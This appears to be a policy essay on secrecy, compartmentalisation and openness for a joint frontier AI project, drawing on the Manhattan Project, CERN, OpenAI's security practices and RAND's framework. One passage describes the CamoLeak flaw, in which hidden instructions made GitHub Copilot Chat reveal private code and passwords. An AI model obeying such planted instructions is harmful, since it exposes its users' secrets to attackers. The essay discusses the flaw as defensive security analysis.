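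J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, therefore held a weekly colloquium where scientists discussed the laboratory's problems. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office, Groves complained that the meetings covered too much of the overall project, and Oppenheimer replied that they were good for morale. They agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details from the sites in Chicago and Oak Ridge, although Los Alamos needed that information.

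The scientists designed and built the weapons in less than three years. Nobody can say how much the colloquium contributed to that speed, because there was no Los Alamos without one to compare. The physicist Richard Feynman later described a case closer to a test, in which young army technicians were doing calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They had solved three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then got permission for Feynman to tell them what they were working on, and they solved nine in the next three months. This is one man's recollection, and the group also reorganised its work in that period, so learning the purpose of the work may not account for all of the improvement.

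The compromise also weakened security. Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union, was a scientist in the theoretical division, so he had the wider access that scientists were given. David Greenglass, an army machinist who also spied for the Soviet Union, did not. His information was much cruder than Fuchs's, partly because he was not a physicist and partly because he had less to steal.

Most of a frontier AI project's technical staff would be more like Oppenheimer's scientists than Groves's machine operators, so strict compartments would slow down a larger share of staff than in the Manhattan Project. A colloquium inside each compartment would keep some of the benefit of open discussion. Members could speak freely to perhaps 50 colleagues, but the project would have to accept that a spy among them would hear everything discussed there.

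### "Information tenting" at OpenAI

OpenAI has tried a modern version of Groves's rule. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was practising "information tenting", which restricts who may see sensitive algorithms and new products. According to Dataconomy (2025), while OpenAI was developing its o1 model, only staff with explicit clearance for the project could discuss it in shared offices. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, adds that OpenAI's computers could reach the internet only through company-approved connections. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that the company also tightened its vetting of staff. All three articles rely on the Financial Times, whose sources were unnamed.

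Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, published in November 2026 and carried in full by NDTV, gave a different picture. Employees had worried about research documentation on GitHub and in the chat service Slack, as well as the code store open to much of the staff. Some took their concerns to the board and came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and has restricted access to sensitive work.

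The two accounts may both be true. A company can restrict access to its most important project and leave the rest of its work open to all employees, and OpenAI's reply is consistent with that. But a thief needs only one employee's password to read what every employee can read, and two break-ins described in the Reuters story illustrate the risk of leaving work open. In 2023 a hacker took details about GPT-4 from Slack, and OpenAI said in its defence that the intruder had reached only channels available to the whole company. In July 2026 researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into several employees' ChatGPT accounts and from there reached internal systems, including the main code store.

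Need-to-know rules can also hinder people who check for danger. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling confidential information. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* that the case raised questions about oversight and independent testing. Whatever happened in that case, a researcher checking whether a model is dangerous may need to see how several teams built it. A joint project would face the same difficulty with its members' auditors. It should decide in advance which auditors may cross compartments, and give them extra protection because spies would gain the most by recruiting them.

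### AI assistants that know too much

An AI assistant that can read all of a project's files is in effect on the access list for every compartment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant might complete an engineer's program with a method from a team whose work she isn't allowed to see. This could happen without her intending or noticing it. Someone looking for restricted material could ask for it, as Alfozan allegedly did.

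Outsiders can exploit such assistants too. In 2025 researchers found CamoLeak, a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that let an attacker use hidden instructions to make the assistant reveal code and passwords from a victim's private files.

The remedy depends on how the assistant gets its information. If it looks up documents to answer a question, it can check each time whether the person asking may read them. If it learned from the documents during training, the project can't control which of them a user learns about through the assistant, and can only restrict who uses it. RAND's framework calls for controls on using insights as training data from ISL2 onwards, and bans outside cloud-based coding assistants at ISL4. A project with 40 compartments could train a separate assistant for each, but each would have less information to draw on than a single assistant trained on everything.

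### Operational security in five steps

Compartments govern documents and meetings, whereas operational security deals with what an observer can piece together without seeing either. American analysts developed the method during the Vietnam War, when they found that the enemy could anticipate air raids from routine preparations such as notices to air traffic controllers. The standard process has five steps:

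1. Identify the critical information.
2. Analyse the threats.
3. Look for weaknesses.
4. Assess the risk.
5. Apply countermeasures.

Suppose a project trains its models in Texas, does most of its research in London and runs experiments in Tokyo. Its list of **critical information** should be short, or staff will ignore it. It might include the date and size of the next training run, the names of the people in the most sensitive compartments, and the ideas that have failed. Knowing what doesn't work could save a rival months, and staff may not think of failed ideas as secrets.

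Analyzing **threats** means working out who wants this information and how they might get it. This is delicate in a joint project, because the members' intelligence services would be the natural choice to do the work. Each could describe the threat from outside states, but none is likely to describe the threat it poses itself, so the project would need some analysts of its own.

Participants in RAND's workshop consistently treated human intelligence, meaning spying through people, as the most serious threat. It includes bribery, extortion, seduction, placing a trained agent among job applicants, and elicitation, which is drawing out information through seemingly innocent conversation. Elicitation works well on researchers because they enjoy talking about their work and may not realise which details are sensitive. Three of the 20 participants specialised in this kind of attack, which may have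 raised its ranking.

### Conferences and borders

The third step, the search for **weaknesses**, is most of the work, and a project with three sites would find many of them in travel. Researchers go to conferences to hear new ideas and to be seen. A stranger who asks a clever question after a talk is usually just interested, but some may be trying to collect information. Refusing to answer can itself reveal something if the speaker answers every other question. It helps if each team agrees beforehand what its members may say, and if two people go together so that one can help the other out of an awkward conversation. The project's publication policy should cover what they may present.

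Conferences also give attackers an excuse to send things. People who had attended a scientific meeting in Houston received discs in the post containing the proceedings and malware from a highly capable hacking group. The case came to light some years later, in 2015.

Staff would also carry devices across borders. US customs officers can search a traveller's phone or laptop without a warrant, and British police can examine devices at airports without suspecting the traveller of a crime or anything else. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that states often use airport security checks as cover for accessing people's devices, and that the most capable spies can also get to a laptop left in a hotel room. If 100 staff each made six return trips a year between the sites with a laptop, those laptops would cross a border 1,200 times a year.

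The simplest precaution is to travel with an empty laptop, or none, and use a machine at the other site. For things that have to travel, the founding treaty could give the project's sealed shipments the same protection as a diplomatic bag, which the host country may not open. A thief inside the project could use that protection to smuggle out stolen material, so two people from different countries should pack each shipment.

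### Homes, families and strangers

RAND's substantial restrictions on remote work begin at ISL4. Below that level, some researchers will work at home, where a flatmate could overhear them or someone could see their screen through a window. In a project with several member states, the flatmate might well work for a foreign ministry. Offices are also less private than people assume. In a 2016 experiment that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, testers visited 46 companies in eight countries and tried to read sensitive information from screens and desks. They succeeded in 91% of their attempts, and nearly half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

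Families can reveal a schedule without knowing any secrets. If several London researchers take their children out of school for the spring term and rent houses near the Texas data centre, a neighbour can guess that something is about to start there. The project could rotate staff between sites throughout the year, so that a move before a training run would not stand out. It should also brief employees' spouses and partners on the risks, since they have not been vetted or trained and may never have heard of elicitation.

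The leading companies already teach their staff about such approaches. According to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint, in one scenario from OpenAI's training, a spy brings a child to a San Francisco playground, makes small talk with an employee who is there with their own child, and asks about work. The training also covers offers of money, eavesdroppers in cafes and attempts at seduction. OpenAI tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to use filters that hide their screens on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case kitchen or cleaning staff are working for someone else. Anthropic and Google have given their employees similar warnings.

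These habits take very little time or money, but no published evidence shows how well they work. A joint project would also have to adapt them. For example, a Japanese researcher in Texas may be glad to meet anyone who speaks Japanese, and that person could be a homesick neighbour or an intelligence officer from a member state. Staff shouldn't have to decide which, so they need an easy way to report an odd conversation and a security office that doesn't treat the report as an admission of wrongdoing.

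### Recruiters and people who leave

Someone posing as a recruiter has a plausible reason to ask a researcher about her work, and many researchers already describe theirs in online profiles. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn of fake research partnerships and front companies that offer consulting work or investment. The project could give staff an approved description of their jobs for profiles and CVs. It should avoid punishing staff for considering other jobs, because they would then be unlikely to report a recruiter who asked suspicious questions.

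Real recruiters can legally do as much damage, because a competitor that hires the right person may not need to steal files. Wilkins relates that in 2025 OpenAI researchers reportedly received offers from Meta with signing bonuses of $100 million or more.

Under RAND's framework, when someone leaves, the organisation cancels her access, collects her devices, confirms that she has no copies and reminds her of her duty of confidentiality, but she still remembers the work. If a compartment of 50 replaces ten people a year, then after five years 100 people will know at least part of its work, and half of them will no longer work there. If each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking each year, the yearly chance of a leak will have roughly doubled, to 9.5%.

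The usual precaution when a researcher leaves is to let her sensitive knowledge go out of date before she can join a competitor. The project could move her to less sensitive work for her last six months, or pay her to stay at home. This works for insights that give a lead of only weeks or months, but not for the few that stay valuable for years. How long the project could keep her from joining a competitor would depend on where she worked. British courts will enforce a reasonable non-compete agreement, but California, where many of the competitors are, treats most such agreements as void.

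A researcher who leaves the project might go home to work for her own government, which helped pay for the research and may feel entitled to hear about it. The founders should decide in advance whether member governments may question their returning nationals about the project, because a researcher would find it hard to refuse her new employer.

### Ranking the risks

A project can't fix every weakness, so the fourth step compares the **risks** by combining how likely each leak is with how much harm it would do. In an invented example, a rival has a 50% chance each year of learning the date of the next training run, which would shorten the project's lead by a week, and a 2% chance of learning the training recipe, which would shorten it by a year. The expected losses are half a week and about one week, so the recipe deserves about twice as much attention as the date, although the date is 25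 times as likely to leak. A real project could only guess at its own numbers, but even rough guesses can stop a security office from putting most of its effort into the leaks it sees most often.

The last step is to choose **countermeasures** and check what an adversary could learn from them, because a precaution can reveal what it is meant to hide. If the project banned foreign travel for the 50 people who know its most valuable method, they would cancel their conference talks in the same month, and a spy service could identify them from the revised programmes. A ban covering several hundred people would hide the 50 among them, but most of those people would give up travel only to serve as cover.

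## Openness and secrecy

Compartments determine what each employee may see. A joint project must also decide what to tell its member governments, other developers and the public. Debates about this often use "openness" to mean four different things without distinguishing them.

### Four kinds of openness

| Kind | Who gets it | What they receive | Can the project take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
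| Publishing research | Anyone | Methods and results | No |
| Releasing weights | Anyone with enough computers | A working copy of the model | No |
| Inspection by members | People whom member governments name | A view of sites, records and tests | Partly, since inspectors remember what they saw |
| Telling the public | Anyone | What the project is building, why, and how dangerous it is | No, but a thief gains little from it |

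A project can be open in one respect and closed in others. Developers of "open" models often release the weights but keep the training data and code to themselves (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). Outsiders can then run and alter the model, but they can't rebuild it. A laboratory could instead publish its training methods and guard the weights. Nuclear plants admit international inspectors but publish very little, and governments announce new submarines without releasing the plans.

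In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Calibrating Openness in AI*, which favours openness, also treats it as several choices that serve different ends. According to the paper, releasing weights spreads the technology, while short documentation is enough for outsiders to audit it.

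The distinction matters because the people asking for openness want different things. A Dutch minister who fears that the United States is secretly training another model needs inspectors, because published papers wouldn't reassure her. A start-up in Lisbon wants the weights, or perhaps just cheap access to the model.

### The CERN model

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) contains the best-known rule in favour of openness. Under Article II, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) compares CERN's rule with the commitment to peaceful use at the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, Russia, and with German "civil clauses", which commit institutions to civilian work.

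CERN's rule bars military work and requires publication, and each requirement supports the other. A member has little reason to use the laboratory for weapons research if its rivals will read the results, and scientists who do no military work have little reason to hide anything. Publication also takes the place of inspections, because every member can read what the others read.

An open AI project would avoid most of the security problem. Spies would have little to steal, so the project could hire from any country with ordinary background checks and let its teams talk freely. Outside scientists would find its mistakes. No founder could quietly turn the results into a private advantage, which other plans try to prevent with elaborate safeguards.

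Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead a European confederation of AI laboratories, list six reasons for CERN's success. One is that scientists come from all over Europe for a time and take what they learn back to their home institutions. Members of an open laboratory benefit from this exchange, but in a secret laboratory it could leak the methods that the project is trying to protect. The other five reasons are a treaty, independence from industry and from any single nation, a governing body that mixes scientists and politicians, stable public money, and a single location. Publication isn't on the list, so a government could accept all six and still want the project to keep its methods secret.

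CERN's members don't have to be as open as CERN itself. Article III lets each state withhold any information it believes would harm its security if released. An AI project could copy this too, and publish its own results without asking members to reveal what their national laboratories know.

### Does frontier AI meet CERN's condition?

CERN can publish everything because its founders chose a subject with no direct military use. CERN's Convention limits the laboratory to fundamental research, mainly on high-energy particles, and lists the machines it may build, which do not include reactors or uranium enrichment equipment. An army can't use a newly discovered particle, and a state that wanted to repeat the experiment would need its own accelerator.

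Frontier AI doesn't meet this condition. A model that finds software flaws for a bank's security team can find the same flaws for an attacker. Copied weights are also ready to run, so putting them to use may take very little engineering.

Article II bans work done *for* military requirements. A joint AI project could fully obey that ban and still publish a training method that every army would adopt. In particle physics, a project that does no military work will produce almost nothing of military use. This isn't true in AI, so a joint project could sensibly adopt CERN's ban on military work but reject its requirement to publish results.

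A defender of openness might reply that nearly every general technology helps armies. The World Wide Web came from CERN, and armed forces use it every day, but it gave no country a decisive advantage and its civilian benefits were enormous. Whether the same is true of AI depends on how powerful the next models are. A laboratory that worked somewhat behind the frontier, as the new European initiative may, could follow CERN's rule fairly comfortably, but MacAskill's project could not, because it aims to build AGI before anyone else.

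Some of a frontier project's work, such as definitions of an AI accident or standards for testing, could be shared almost as openly as CERN's. But publishing all its safety research would sometimes help rivals build stronger models. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of training on human feedback, a safety technique that also makes models perform better.

### The case for strict secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for secrecy in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to decide military competition between states, and argues that a rival who stole a model's weights at the right moment could immediately match years of work. He worries even more about the theft of research methods. He estimates that American companies' unpublished techniques could be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times more computing power.

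He thinks a project could keep such secrets, because only dozens of people need to know the details of any one breakthrough. Quantitative trading firms already protect strategies that an employee could give away in an hour. But he believes security against states would require a government project with isolated data centres, security clearances, constant monitoring of staff and prison for leakers.

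Aschenbrenner's main historical example comes from 1940, when Enrico Fermi measured how graphite absorbs neutrons and found that it could probably be used in a reactor. Leo Szilard persuaded him, with difficulty, not to publish. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured the same property, got it wrong, and had no published figure to check his result against. The German programme turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner considers the mistake that doomed it.

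The story is evidence that one unpublished number can matter a great deal, but it is weaker evidence than he suggests. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, realised that impurities in the graphite had spoiled the measurement, and the army appears to have judged pure graphite too expensive. Fermi's secrecy also hindered the research very little, because he withheld one paper and went on discussing the result with the colleagues who needed it.

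Aschenbrenner answers the objection that security slows research by arguing that a country is better off keeping all its secrets and working at 90% of full speed than working at full speed and losing everything. Over two years, a 10% slowdown would set research back by 2.4 months, so secrecy is worthwhile if it protects more of the lead than that. But the 10% is his own figure. If strict rules cut the speed to 60%, the delay would be 9.6 months, and a joint project would also lose the researchers and members who refused to work under such rules.

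Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, and no public evidence shows whether he was right.

Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, reaches a similar conclusion, although he says he values transparency deeply and has written extensively about the harms of excessive government secrecy. He argues that a company can disclose its safety tests in full and still have its models stolen, because disclosure does nothing to keep spies out. He proposes that the government treat high-risk models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets and leave low-risk models unregulated. For models in between, the state would require safety evaluations and disclosure but enforce secrecy for weights and new algorithms.

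Arnold's scheme therefore also has grades. He disagrees with advocates of graded openness mainly about how much of a frontier project's work belongs in the top grade and whether a government or the project decides.

### Graded openness

The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank behind the CERN for AI proposals, has the most developed plan for a middle course. Its first report divides the institution's work into two tiers. Most research would be in an open lower tier with security at RAND's SL1 or SL2. The upper tier, at SL3 or SL4, would hold models that exceed internal risk thresholds, some defensive technology, and a unit that collects reports of AI dangers and passes them to the right authorities. Governments would have to meet strict cybersecurity standards before receiving information from the upper tier.

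Petropoulos and colleagues added rules for releasing models. The institution would at first give away its model weights. Once open release became too dangerous, it would license them to qualified companies. Customers could use the most dangerous models only through the institution's own service. Full members would have access to the upper tier, and partial members only to the less sensitive work. Openness would be the default for everything else, and a programme that hid information without a clear security reason could be shut down.

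This plan would let most staff go on publishing and let guards concentrate on a small part of the work. It can also adapt. If companies released open models as good as the best closed ones, the institution would build on them, and if open models became too dangerous, it would develop its own in secret.

It also has weaknesses. SL4 is not meant to stop a top state's highest-priority operation, though the think tank accepts that the upper tier might later need SL5. Licensing weights also creates more copies to steal. If ten companies each held the weights and each had an independent 3% chance a year of having them stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 26%.

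Research can also become sensitive after it is published, which is a harder problem. A minor paper from the lower tier may turn out to contain much of a later breakthrough, and nobody can withdraw it. Unnecessary secrecy is easier to correct, since the project can always publish later. But managers may also call something secret because it is embarrassing, and outsiders would find it hard to distinguish this from a real security concern. The plan therefore depends on who sorts the material and whether anyone independent checks their decisions.

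### What openness does to a race

Bostrom's paper gives reasons for being more open about some subjects than others. He expects more openness to be mostly good for society in the short term, but the long-term effects are harder to judge. He thinks openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly good for both present and future generations, but that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten the competition just before someone builds advanced AI.

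A tighter race is dangerous because safety work takes time. Suppose a project is 12 months ahead of its nearest rival and needs six months to make its new model safe. It can do the work and still finish six months ahead. If publishing its methods has cut its lead to three months, the same work would put it three months behind. It might then skip the work, or do it and lose to a less careful rival. Bostrom's main concern is that competitors in this position will accept a higher risk of catastrophe to be first.

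Publishing the safety method as well doesn't fully solve this. The rival could use it, but would also lose six months by doing so. Sharing safety research helps most when the method adds little delay, because everyone can then adopt it without falling behind.

Openness about capabilities is the most doubtful case. In a mathematical model that Bostrom built with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, the danger rises as competing teams learn more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is only just behind has a strong reason to skimp on safety. But rivals may also overestimate each other and race against a threat that doesn't exist, in which case a truthful announcement could calm them. A project could reduce the danger by telling the public what its current models can do without revealing how far along the next one is.

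Chatham House quotes Bostrom's 2017 observation that "leading AI developers operate with a high degree of openness". By 2024, according to Aschenbrenner, the leading companies had stopped publishing their advances. A frontier project that published everything today would therefore reveal much more to its rivals than it would have in 2017. But secrecy makes it easier for a small group to keep the benefits of AI, and the power that comes with it, for itself, which the smaller founders of a joint project would fear.

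### Does secrecy defeat the project's purpose?

A critic of secret joint projects could argue as follows:

1. Governments join the project to share control of powerful AI.
2. They can't control what they can't see.
3. Everyone who sees the work can leak it.
4. The project must therefore choose between members who control nothing and secrets that spread to every member.

The first and third premises are broadly true. The second is too simple, because different decisions require different knowledge. To vote on releasing a model, a government needs to know what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. It doesn't need to know how to train the model, just as a minister can decide whether to license a power station without being able to build one. This narrows the conflict considerably, but members still need to know that what they are told is true.

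**Cleared inspectors** are the most direct way to inform member governments without revealing the project's methods. Each member could name two or three technical experts, who would pass the project's vetting, work on site and report to their governments. They could answer questions fixed in the treaty, such as whether the test results are genuine and whether anyone has started a training run without the board's approval, and give some reasons for their answers without describing the methods.

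Inspectors can detect widespread cheating while seeing only a small share of a site's training jobs. Suppose a site runs 200 jobs a month, and 20 of them break the rules. Inspectors who open ten jobs chosen at random each month have a 66% chance of finding at least one of the 20 in the first month. If the cheating continues at the same rate for three months, the chance rises to 96%, although they have opened only 5% of the jobs. A monthly sample of ten would miss a single forbidden run 95% of the time, so inspectors would also need to check every very large run. They would have to compare the site's logs with its electricity use as well, because managers could leave a run out of the logs.

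Deciding whom the inspectors should work for is harder. CERN's staff must not take instructions from any government, and its member states have agreed not to try to influence them. An inspector under that rule would be better at protecting secrets but less useful to her own government, which might not believe an official it couldn't question. If she answered to her government, it could ask her for the training recipe. Treaty wording can't remove this conflict, but a fixed list of permitted questions would make an improper request easy to recognise.

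Technical checks can confirm a fact without showing anyone the weights. For example, members may want to confirm that the model they are releasing is the one their experts tested. A computer inside the secure area can calculate a fingerprint of the weight file, a number of perhaps 32 bytes that changes completely if anyone alters a single weight. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the fingerprint, so inspectors can keep a copy from the day of the tests. The computer calculates the fingerprint again before release, and if the two match, the file is the same.

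Bucknall and colleagues distinguish between confirming a claim and discovering new information. An inspector who checks whether a model was trained on a particular dataset learns one fact, but one who has to find out what the model was trained on may learn most of the method. They consider research on confirming claims a relatively promising area for cooperation, even between rivals, partly because proving how much computing power a training run used does little to help anyone build a better model.

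These checks have limits too. A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the tests were any good, or that no second model exists. Methods for verifying how a data centre uses its chips are at an early stage, and mathematical proofs of a program's behaviour don't yet work for language models. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that inspectors in a data centre might learn about its hardware and weak points, and that a state helping to design a check could hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to cheat later. They suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

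**Channels for staff to report wrongdoing** can reveal what inspectors miss, since an engineer who works on a model every day may notice a hidden training run long before an inspector does. Petropoulos and colleagues include whistleblower protections and public safety assessments among the measures that would keep the institution they propose accountable. But ordinary whistleblower protections are poorly suited to secret work. The EU's 2019 directive on whistleblowers, for instance, leaves national rules on classified information in force, so an employee who told a newspaper about a classified danger might still go to prison.

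A better model is the procedure for US intelligence staff, who can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, an internal watchdog with the right clearance, and through that office to committees of Congress. A joint project could have a small panel of cleared people from several member countries. The panel would need access to every compartment and a duty to tell all member countries, within a fixed time, about any serious breach it found. It should also protect staff who are honestly mistaken, because people who see only part of the project will sometimes misread what they see. A spy could use the channel to send secrets out, so reports should stay inside the secure area.

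These measures answer most of the critic's argument for members that want assurance, but much less of it for members that joined to acquire the technology. If a government expects its scientists to bring the training methods home, secrecy does defeat its purpose in joining, so the founders should settle this before anyone signs.

### Sorting five pieces of information

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a test for what the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that evaluate advanced models, should give to an international network of similar institutes. Under this test, the institutes should by default share any item that seems worth sharing if it contains no proprietary research or research that could improve capabilities, and if a leak could neither advance capabilities nor harm national security. They should keep other items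 from the network for now, though they might share them with a trusted ally. Unclear cases need individual judgement.

A joint project differs from Thurnherr's network because its members own the information. It should also ask whether outsiders need the item to protect themselves. With those changes, five items might sort as follows:

| Item | Who sees it first | Who sees it later |
|---|---|---|
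| Safety evaluation method | Everyone gets the general standards and software; members' safety institutes get the detailed tests for dangerous abilities | Everyone, when the project retires a test and judges it harmless |
| Training-efficiency gain | Staff who need it; the board learns how large the gain is | Everyone, once rivals have matched it |
| Dangerous-capability result | Members' safety institutes and the responsible agencies, within days | The public gets a summary before the model's release |
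| Security flaw shared by other developers | The supplier of the faulty product, the same day; then every exposed developer | The public, after the repair or within about 90 days |
| Model weights | Only systems in the secure area; approved testers can question the model | Licensed users or the public, for older models that pass a strict test |

**The safety evaluation method** needs to be split into parts with different levels of openness. Thurnherr counts standards and testing software, such as the UK institute's testing platform, Inspect, among her "no brainers" for sharing, because they help other institutes do good work and reveal little. She puts detailed methods in a "gray area", since instructions for eliciting a dangerous ability from a model would also help someone who wanted to use that ability. A practical reason to delay publishing test questions is that a good score no longer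 means much if a developer's next model has trained on them.

**The training-efficiency gain** should stay secret longest among the research results, because it keeps its value to a rival and outsiders don't need it for their own protection. Publishing it could also weaken the project's own rules. If the method made training three times as efficient, a country could stay just under MacAskill's limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations for unapproved training and still get a model that would previously have taken almost 3 × 10<sup>27</sup>. The board should review whether to keep the method secret every six months or so, because guarding a method that competitors already use costs money and annoys researchers with no benefit.

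A joint project should depart from Thurnherr's advice on dangerous-capability results. She would keep results from before a model's release out of the international network, because a leak could help competitors and damage the institutes' relations with the companies. But suppose tests show that a new model could help someone with ordinary training make a nerve agent. In a joint project, the members have to vote on the release, and they can't do so responsibly without knowing what the model did, how reliable the test was and whether the safeguards hold. Only the few specialists who have to check the result should see the exact questions that produced it. The public should learn that the danger exists and what the project has done about it, but not how to reproduce the result.

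**The security flaw** should be shared fastest. If a fault in widely used software exposes the project's weights, it probably exposes other developers' weights too, and a spy may already know about it. The project should tell the supplier first, so a fix is ready before the news spreads, and then warn every developer at risk, including those in rival countries. Warning rivals will be unpopular, but a dangerous model stolen from a Chinese company could do as much harm as one stolen from the project. The 90-day limit follows a common practice among security researchers and keeps slow suppliers from hiding a fault indefinitely.

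Members' intelligence services may want to keep the flaw secret so that they can exploit it. The United States has a formal procedure for deciding when to do this. The founding treaty should forbid the project from withholding a warning for that reason, since the other members' systems would stay exposed. The project can still keep its own incident report secret. Thurnherr puts detailed reports of attacks on AI companies in her most restricted category because they reveal where a company is weak. Developers can repair the flaw without knowing how a thief got through the project's other defences.

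**The weights** stay in the secure area while the model is new, but outside researchers can still study it. Özcan and colleagues recommend sandboxes, in which people experiment with a model without getting the weights. For some models, they also recommend letting only verified researchers download the weights. Medical databases such as the UK Biobank already share sensitive records with approved scientists in a similar way. A download is much riskier than a sandbox, because one careless recipient can make the model public permanently.

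Before releasing an older model to everyone, the project should test it with its safeguards removed, since people can remove them with further training at little cost. Licence terms offer little protection. Özcan and colleagues report allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open models although the licence forbade it. The project should also consider what a release would add to the models people can already download. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If the gap is still in that range, a model the project has held back for two years will often give outsiders little they don't already have.
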